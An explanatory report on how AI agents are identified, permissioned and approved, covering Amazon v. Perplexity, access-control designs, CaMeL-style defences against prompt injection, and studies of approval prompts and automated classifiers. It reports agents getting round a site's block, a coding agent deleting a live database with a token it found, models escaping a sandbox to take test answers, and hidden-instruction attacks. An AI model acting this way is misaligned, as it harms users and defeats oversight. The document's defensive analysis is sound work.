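A website can refuse an agent even when the agent's user has authorised it. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon from inside the user's account. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that Comet did neither, and that Amazon couldn't distinguish the assistant from a human customer. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports two further allegations from the complaint: that Comet used the same browser identifier as Google Chrome, and that within 24 hours of Amazon putting up a technical barrier, Perplexity released an update that got around it.

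In October 2025 Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba sent Perplexity a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, accusing it of refusing to "operate transparently". Amazon then sued, and on 9 March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge found strong evidence of a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, because Perplexity had continued to access those systems after receiving the letter. On that view, the user's permission wasn't enough without Amazon's. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

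On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the order, describing the assistant as "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning, which depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The court therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

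The ruling is narrow. The court said it was not setting up a new legal regime for agents, and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the ruling leaves other kinds of claim open, including contract claims. The result might also differ for an agent that signs in from its provider's own servers. In a footnote, the court said Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. This could move the legal risk from Perplexity to its customers, as the law professor Eric Goldman points out in comments on McCarthy's article.

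On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said that passwords go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

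As of late September 2026, no injunction kept Perplexity off Amazon, and the contract claims were undecided. The August ruling did not require Amazon to let any agent in. OAuth wouldn't settle whether agents get access, because a service has to choose to accept their tokens. If it refuses, users who still want an agent to shop for them will let it work inside their own signed-in browser or give it their password, the two arrangements that make an agent hardest to identify.

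### Gatekeeping and privacy

The main objection to making agents identify themselves is that websites can use the information to shut them out for commercial reasons, as the Amazon dispute illustrates. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and agents don't look at advertisements. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports Perplexity's argument that the March order would let any platform block outside agents regardless of what its users want. Blocking also gives agents a reason to disguise themselves. A browser identifier is only text that any program can send, so an agent that poses as Chrome may get through where one that gives its real name is blocked.

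Amazon has reasons beyond advertising for excluding agents. In its request for a rehearing, summarised in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), it argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents. It has also compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The security concern is real, since an agent with access to a customer's account can spend that customer's money, but it is a better reason to identify agents than to exclude them all. A shop that can verify which agent is visiting could let it in with a spending limit, rather than having to block whatever looks automated. Staying anonymous didn't stop Amazon from blocking Muse, which Amazon says never identified itself.

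Some people have good reasons not to identify the agents they use. In their brief in *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. The brief is about criminal law, but the same worry applies to making agents identify themselves. A reporter who uses an agent to check whether a shop charges some customers more would learn little if the shop could recognise the agent and show it different prices. The case for compulsory identification is therefore much stronger when an agent signs in and buys something than when it reads public pages.

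Whoever issues the identifiers could also become a gatekeeper. Blycha and colleagues want an independent legal registry, and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. That would give a bank someone to pursue, but it could also shut out hobbyists who can't afford to register. Ramil and colleagues object that a central registrar suits agents badly, because people can copy and retire them very quickly across platforms that don't trust each other. In their scheme, an agent's identifier comes from its own cryptographic key, without central approval. But anyone can create such identifiers at almost no cost, as they assume in their threat model. A new identifier shows that its holder has a certain key, but the holder needs a further credential, from an issuer the bank trusts, to show that a real company stands behind it.

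Giving an agent a permanent identifier makes its user easier to track. If someone's agent presents the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bookshop and a political website, the three can combine their records even if none of them has the person's name. OpenID Connect partly solves this problem for human users by letting a sign-in provider give each site a different identifier for the same person. Providers could do the same for agents. The sites then couldn't easily match their records, but an investigator could still ask the provider who was behind a particular visit. However, the provider may learn every site the agent signs in to, so users have to trust it more.

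Ramil and colleagues build on digital credentials that let an agent present a single fact, such as that a registered company is responsible for it, without revealing the rest of its record. How much a site needs to know depends on what the agent is doing there. A bank has to know whose money it is moving, while a newspaper might need to know only that a visitor is automated. Amazon already knows the name of any signed-in customer, so learning that an agent is placing the order adds fairly little.

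## Permission: what an agent is able to do

Once a bank can tell the invoice agent's payments from the clerk's, it can apply different rules to them. Those rules should distinguish between what people tell an agent to do, what they allow it to do and what it is able to do. The clerk tells the invoice agent to pay this week's supplier invoices. The company allows it to pay suppliers already on file, up to a limit. But if the agent's credentials also work for adding suppliers and changing account numbers, it is able to do those things too, whether or not anyone intended it.

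An instruction limits an agent only if the model follows it. If the company adds "never pay a new account" to the agent's instructions, a bad payment becomes less likely but is still possible. A check in the bank's software blocks the payment regardless of what the model has read. Designing permissions mostly means reducing what the agent is able to do until it matches what the company allows.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

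The rule of least privilege, which limits a program to the access its task needs, is one of eight design principles for secure computers in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). With less access, a faulty program does less damage, and investigators have fewer programs to examine after a misuse. Two of the other principles support it by requiring the system to check every access and to refuse whatever nobody has expressly permitted. If an administrator leaves something off a list of permissions, legitimate work stops and someone complains, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions can go unnoticed for years.

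Under least privilege, the invoice agent can't delete e-mails, add suppliers or edit orders, because it doesn't need to do any of these to pay invoices. It can still pay them, which is both its job and the most dangerous thing it does.

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy explains how a program can do harm with access it legitimately needs. In the 1970s, Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had a compiler (a program that translates code) that saved usage statistics in a protected directory. For this, Tymshare let the compiler write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user who had no permission to change the billing file gave its name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

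Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and couldn't specify which one it was using for a given file. Special rules about file names didn't help much, because each new restriction broke some legitimate program. His last attempt at a rule for when a program could open a file needed fourteen ANDs and ORs.

His solution was a capability, which in security engineering means an unforgeable ticket that both names an object and gives its holder access to it. (The term here has nothing to do with how capable an agent is.) The user would pass the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing a file name. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

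An agent that reads outsiders' messages has the same problem as the compiler, but worse. The invoice agent gets its authority to pay from the company, but it may get the account number from whoever wrote the invoice. The compiler had separate lines of code for its statistics and its debugging output, whereas a model can't reliably tell the company's instructions from an outsider's. Tymshare's user could choose only a file name, but someone who hides an instruction in an invoice can also try to choose the action.

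Part of Hardy's remedy still works for agents. Suppose the payment tool accepts only a reference to an open order, and the payment software looks up the supplier's account. An invoice can still contain a false account number, but the agent has nowhere to enter it.

### Rules by tool, function, value and context

Companies usually assign access by role, so that everyone in accounts payable can do the same things. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe a finer system, which Microsoft engineers designed for agents that work on a large cloud provider's network. It checks every tool call in five layers. For the invoice agent, these would be:

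1. **Platform.** The agent must belong to a group that may use the company's systems at all.
2. **Tool.** It may use the bank connection but not, for example, the payroll system.
3. **Function.** Within the bank connection, it may submit a payment but not add a payee.
4. **Parameter.** The values it submits, such as the amount, must fall within set limits.
5. **Context.** The circumstances must be right, for example that a clerk has started a payment run.

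The system verifies the credentials of the agent and of the person it works for before running these checks. Any layer can block the call, and the system also blocks anything that no rule permits. An agent can do only what the person's permissions, its own role and the context all allow, so an agent working for the clerk could never do more than the clerk.

Refusing tool calls by default was essential because agents regularly tried to call tools outside their assigned set, including some the model had wrongly treated as permitted. Rules based on function were too coarse on their own. An agent allowed to query devices, with no limit on which ones, could have mapped the whole network.

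Rules about values can have gaps too. One sample policy blocks changes to any environment whose name begins with "prod-", short for production, the live system. The rule would not cover a live database named "main". A list of permitted names would be safer, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave.

On the most sensitive systems, agents can only read. When an agent finds a fix, it passes the fix to a "playbook", a fixed sequence of steps that people have already written and tested, and the playbook makes the change. The payment tool works in much the same way. The agent chooses the order, and fixed software looks up the supplier's account and makes the payment.

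Over eight months with more than 20 agents, Malik and colleagues counted no unauthorised changes. They detected 47 attempts by agents to exceed their permissions, all of which the system blocked. It also wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. How demanding this test was is hard to judge, because they mention thousands of operations a day in one place and 450 agent operations a day in another. They counted a change as unauthorised only if it violated the policy, so the count excludes any harmful changes that the policy allowed.

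Here is a sample policy for the invoice agent. The system refuses everything outside the table.

| Tool | Function | Permitted values | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Search and read | The invoices mailbox only | A clerk has started a payment run |
| Purchasing system | Look up an order | Orders from the past 12 months | A clerk has started a payment run |
| Purchasing system | Mark an invoice as paid | The invoice that matches the order | The bank has confirmed the payment |
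| Warehouse system | Look up a delivery | Deliveries for the matching order | A clerk has started a payment run |
| Bank | Submit a payment | Up to $500 and no more than the order's value, to the account in the supplier file | The goods have arrived, the order is unpaid and the day's total stays within $5,000 |
| Bank | Prepare a payment for the clerk to release | No more than the order's value, to the account in the supplier file | The goods have arrived and the order is unpaid |
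| Internal messages | Send a summary | The clerk's address only | The payment run has ended |

If the agent follows a hidden instruction to send $400 to a new account, the payment fails because the account isn't in the supplier file, which the agent can't edit. A payment of $41,800 for the paper supplier's $4,180 order fails because the amount is wrong, and the correct payment goes to the clerk for release. If a supplier attaches an old $200 invoice to a reminder, the agent can't pay it again because the order is already paid. But the policy can't account for a dispute that nobody has recorded.

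The software that applies these rules must sit where the agent can't go around it. If the agent has a command line and can find the bank's access key in a file, it can bypass the policy by contacting the bank directly. Somebody also has to keep the rules up to date. When Malik and colleagues let the team behind each tool manage that tool's rules, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. Faster changes help security because people who expect to wait a week for each permission have a reason to ask for broad access at the start.

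### Sandboxes and dangerous combinations

A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what a program inside it can reach. The invoice agent's sandbox could be a virtual computer that contains only the agent's files and can connect only to the mail server, the purchasing and warehouse systems, the bank and the company's internal messages. If the agent tried to follow a hidden instruction to upload the supplier list to a stranger's website, the upload would fail.

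A sandbox doesn't prevent harm through the connections it leaves open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who can use an agent's permission to send e-mail to leak confidential data in a plausible message. Sandboxes can also have unintended openings. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to a test. Another model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, used an internet connection that its testers hadn't meant to provide. An invoice agent has less reason to look for a way out, but an attacker could still use a hidden instruction to direct it through such an opening.

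*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, gather the data and send it out. Removing any one prevents the theft, but external communication is hard to remove because it takes so many forms. Even loading an image can leak data, since the agent can put the data in the web address it requests. The invoice agent could leak data through the reference line on a payment.

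Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the idea from stolen data to any harmful change. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work on its own. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

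The invoice agent needs all three. The company could restrict it to e-mails from known suppliers, but a fraudster may have taken over a supplier's account. The company could also have the agent prepare every payment for the clerk to release, but that would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save. Under the sample policy, the agent makes payments of up to $500 on its own, and the checks on the account and the amount serve as the validation. Whether these checks are reliable enough depends on the supplier file, because a fraudster who persuades an employee to change an account number there will also get past them.

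Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session, so a single supplier e-mail counts against everything the agent does in it. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks individual pieces of data instead. It uses two models and an interpreter, whose roles *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

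1. The "privileged" model receives the clerk's instruction but no e-mails. It writes a short program: for each message from this week, extract the order number and the amount, look up the order, check the delivery and pay.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from an e-mail, the interpreter passes the e-mail to the "quarantined" model. This model can return a value, such as "$4,180", but can't call any tools.
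4. The interpreter labels the value with its source and carries the label over to anything the program computes from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. If the policy requires account numbers to come from the supplier file, the interpreter refuses to pay an account number from an e-mail.

The separation ensures that only the privileged model decides which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this control flow integrity. Because the model decides before the system opens any e-mail, an instruction hidden in an e-mail can't add a step. It can still corrupt a value, for example by making the quarantined model return the wrong amount, and only the policy checks in step 5 protect against that.

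The protection also depends on correct labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that CaMeL has no mathematical proof of security and describes ways secrets can leak. For example, a program might set a variable to "rich" and change it to "not rich" if the bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the change happens. When the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, and the program can send it to an outsider, who learns that the balance is high.

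The policy checks can also prevent the agent from completing legitimate tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of agents without it. Garby and colleagues found a much higher cost when they re-ran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. These are the results without any attack, over three runs of 16 tasks:

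| Model inside CaMeL | Runs completed with policy checks off | Runs completed with policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |

No attack succeeded with the policy checks on, and only five of 622 did with them off, so separating the two models provided most of the protection on this benchmark. The policy checks caused most of the lost work. The completion rates are imprecise because they come from only 16 tasks, and the benchmark's attacks are fixed, whereas a real attacker could study the design and adapt. The policy checks also matter more for an agent that moves money in response to e-mails than for one that only summarises them.

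Garby and colleagues cite a similar loss in TypeGuard, a system like CaMeL. When its developers enabled policies, the number of tasks it completed on AgentDojo's workplace-chat suite fell from 15 to 8 out of 21. The developers observed that many of the tasks involve data flows that no secure policy would allow.

Garby and colleagues have since tried to recover some of the lost work with Randori, an agent whose planning model can mark certain untrusted data as acceptable before it has seen any. A program called Lean has checked the security proofs for the software that runs the agent. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded.

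In both cases, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data comes from can't solve this, because the user wanted the agent to follow the file. Without the exceptions, Randori blocked the attack but completed fewer tasks, with one model falling from 36 completed runs to 30. The design doesn't prevent the planning model from making too many exceptions.

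Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with branches for whatever might appear. On a standard benchmark, the adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add steps to the plan but can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent then follows the plan's branch for dismissing cookie notices and clicks on the advertisement. A data policy would help little, because a click means different things on different screens.

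*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems in which several agents work together. A company that adopts one of these designs today will probably have to let its agent refuse some legitimate work or allow exceptions that weaken the protection.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments, in nine seconds. Just over a day later, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

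The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this, it searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

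A single request to Railway deleted both the live data and the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data.

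The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this reply a confession. The reply is good evidence of what the instructions contained but weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

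Crane has an obvious interest in blaming his suppliers, but Railway's own account supports the main technical facts. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote on the company's blog that the agent had found a long-lived token on disk and that Railway's API deleted volumes immediately. A deletion made on the website could be undone for 48 hours. The accounts seem to differ on whether Crane could have created a safer token. Crane wrote that every token gave full access, while Abdelwahab listed four levels of access, from broad to narrow.

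A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion, because Railway would have refused the request even though the agent had ignored its instructions. A sandbox that hid the unrelated file containing the token would also have prevented it. Restricting the network might not have helped, because the agent may have needed to contact Railway for its work on staging.

A policy on the agent's tools would have worked only if the agent couldn't bypass it. The agent contacted Railway directly from a command line, so the check had to be at Railway. A check there would also have used the volume's actual status, which the agent had only guessed.

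Defences against prompt injection would probably have made no difference. Crane mentions no attacker or message from an outsider, so the agent could have complied with the Rule of Two. In CaMeL, the planning model could have written the deletion into its own program. In response, Railway began delaying deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours. This gives the customer time to reverse a mistaken deletion, though it doesn't prevent the mistake.

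### Are tight permissions enough?

A company that tightens an agent's permissions after a case like PocketOS may still need other safeguards. Tight permissions can prevent harm even when the model makes mistakes or someone deceives it. But relying on them almost entirely assumes that someone can work out beforehand exactly what the agent's job requires, and that actions which are harmless one at a time are also harmless together.

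People use agents partly because they can't specify every step of a task. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that listing every action an agent may take is infeasible because agents come up with actions nobody anticipated. They recommend limiting which resources an agent can access instead, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. A company can also reuse its existing rules about who may open which documents.

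Limiting which resources an agent can reach would have protected PocketOS, whose agent had no need to touch the live database. This is harder when the agent's work involves the resource that needs protection. In another 2026 case, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes how the agent ran a command in Terraform, a tool for managing cloud systems, that wiped the live infrastructure behind his course platform. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which made the software treat the live system as safe to delete when it should have removed only duplicates. A ban on all deletion would also have blocked the legitimate clean-up. A separate lock on the database could have saved it, but Grigorev would have had to set it up beforehand.

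People may also loosen a policy too far if it refuses legitimate work. Suppose the paper supplier starts adding an agreed $12 delivery charge. The sample policy refuses these invoices because the total is higher than the order. After a month of complaints, the finance director might allow payments of up to 10% above the order. Any supplier who notices could then overcharge by 10%.

Individually permitted actions can also add up to something the company would never allow. A manager who wants to avoid the clerk's review could split a $5,400 purchase into twelve orders of $450. The agent could pay each one without approval, and the $5,000 daily limit would only delay the last payment until the next day. *CaMeLoT* (2026) identifies a related weakness in CaMeL, whose policies apply at each step and can't easily express rules about a whole run. It adds temporal logic, a formal language for describing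 the order of events. A company could then prohibit its agent from contacting outsiders after reading payroll data, or require it to eventually pay every approved invoice. Someone still has to anticipate a dangerous combination of actions to write a rule against it.

Even one permitted action can do more than its name suggests. Commenting on Anthropic's switch to automated approval in August 2026, Willison described a software package whose instructions tell a coding agent to fetch some files before running the tests. The command looks ordinary, but it runs a second package that steals all the data it can reach. Much programming work requires installing packages, and a policy that lets a coding agent do so would probably allow this attack. Willison responded by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Tight permissions would leave the malicious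 package with less to steal, although it could still run.

Permissions can therefore limit the damage an agent does, but they don't ensure that it acts correctly. Under the sample policy, the invoice agent can spend at most $5,000 a day on its own, and only with suppliers already on file. If someone compares its payments with the company's records every Friday, it could misspend up to $25,000 over five working days before anyone notices. If that is too much, the company could check the payments more often or lower the daily limit, which would send more payments to the clerk.

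## Approval: who clears each action

Under the sample policy, the agent cannot make a payment above $500 until the clerk releases it. Approval is a decision, made before an action, on whether it may go ahead. Monitoring comes later, when someone watches the agent work or reads its log, and by then the money may be gone. Approval also differs from permission, which someone sets in advance for a class of actions. The clerk looks at one payment and can consider things the rules don't cover, such as last week's argument with the supplier.

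Most agents have asked for approval through a prompt, a short message that describes the next action and lets the user allow or refuse it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such approval steps in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026. The alternative is automated approval, in which a second program decides.

### What a prompt depends on

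An approval prompt prevents harm if four things are true:

1. The person reads the request.
2. The person understands what the action will do.
3. The person is able to refuse.
4. The person does refuse when the action is harmful.

If each of these held 80% of the time, given the ones before it, the prompt would stop only 41% of harmful actions.

People often approve an agent's actions without reading the request closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, and the difference remained after adjusting for how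 much they used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

The usual explanation is approval fatigue: people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar pattern among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The agents may have improved over the seven months of the study, which would justify more approvals. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, which looks more like fatigue.

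Even someone who reads an approval prompt may not understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

An action's effect may also depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is harmless, so the approval prompt gives the user no reason to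 refuse.

They tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
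| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with so few volunteers, the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. People also took about twice as long as with the short description and refused harmless requests slightly more often.

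A person can refuse an action only if the software waits for an answer. Summer Yue's agent didn't wait, and nothing outside the model forced it to. Someone must also be there to answer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A prompt at 11 p.m. would have held up the work until morning. Refusing one action also doesn't rule out the approach behind it. If the clerk refuses a $900 payment, an agent might try two payments of $450. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

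Finally, people approve things they have read and understood. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. Some of these approvals were reasonable. For example, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind. But 35% let it read private messages.

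For a second group, a model allowed eight of the actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People in this group approved 46% of those seven. Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter, at least in a session of about 11 minutes.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, more than in either of the other groups, and people had approved 133 of them when prompted.

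### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic compared human approval with automated approval before making automated approval the default in Claude Code in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated approval system.

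The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and automated approval blocked 937 (89%). Automated approval blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Automated approval blocked it | Automated approval allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
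| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. That is 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for automated approval alone, so adding the person would have stopped about one more command in 175. The testers refused 15% of the commands that automated approval blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where they were most needed.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automated approval's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

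There are good reasons for caution. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The testers' own code was not at risk, and some might have read more carefully if it had been. Participants in the other experiments were more vigilant. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests even with the shortest prompt, and Yan's first group refused 60% of the excessive actions.

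But those participants had little to do except judge requests, many of which were bad. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to normal work. The figure for an engineer on a live system could well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times higher to match automated approval on these commands.

### What happens in real use

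Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 97% of the requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. It is more concerning when compared with the experiment and with how the same users respond when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, which they reject 39% of the time. People may reject a plan just because they would prefer another approach, but they must have read it to know that.

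Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that automatically allowed some commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python script, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used a model to grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval.

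This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users had chosen their own mode. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses automated approval for most work but checks each action himself when the agent works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions include more of the jobs that could cause serious harm, and they would look worse even if both kinds of approval worked equally well. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either kind of session goes wrong.

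### How automated approval works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the system as it was in early 2026, when it was still optional:

1. A scanner checks the web pages, files and other content that the agent receives for hidden instructions, and adds a warning to anything suspicious.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules immediately allow low-risk kinds, such as searching files or editing them inside the project.
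3. Other actions, including most commands and web requests, go to a classifier. This is a separate model that gives a quick yes or no on whether to block the action, and it leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning before it answers. The second answer is final.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
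6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person. If nobody is there to ask, as when a script is running the agent, the software stops it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations because a persuasive one might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results because an attacker's text would appear there. But without them, the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the invoice agent submitted a payment, a classifier of this design would receive the account number but not whether it came from the supplier file or a fraudster's e-mail, so a fixed check against the supplier file would still be necessary.

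The second look prevents many interruptions but reduces safety somewhat. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, it cut the share of harmless actions that were blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the second look raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in OpenAI's Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, and a separate reviewing agent decides on requests to act outside it. In the paper's example, based on use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay in the sandbox and 720 need review. The reviewer approves 713 and denies seven. Codex finds another way to continue after four of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other three, so the user gets three questions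 instead of 720.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions of Claude Code started with automated approval on every plan.

### What the automated check misses

In most of the 17% of cases that got through in Anthropic's test, the classifier identified the action as destructive but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

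Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale in an independent test, reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed each agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. In Claude Code, the automated checks approved 54% of the actions that exceeded what the benchmark allowed, compared with 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

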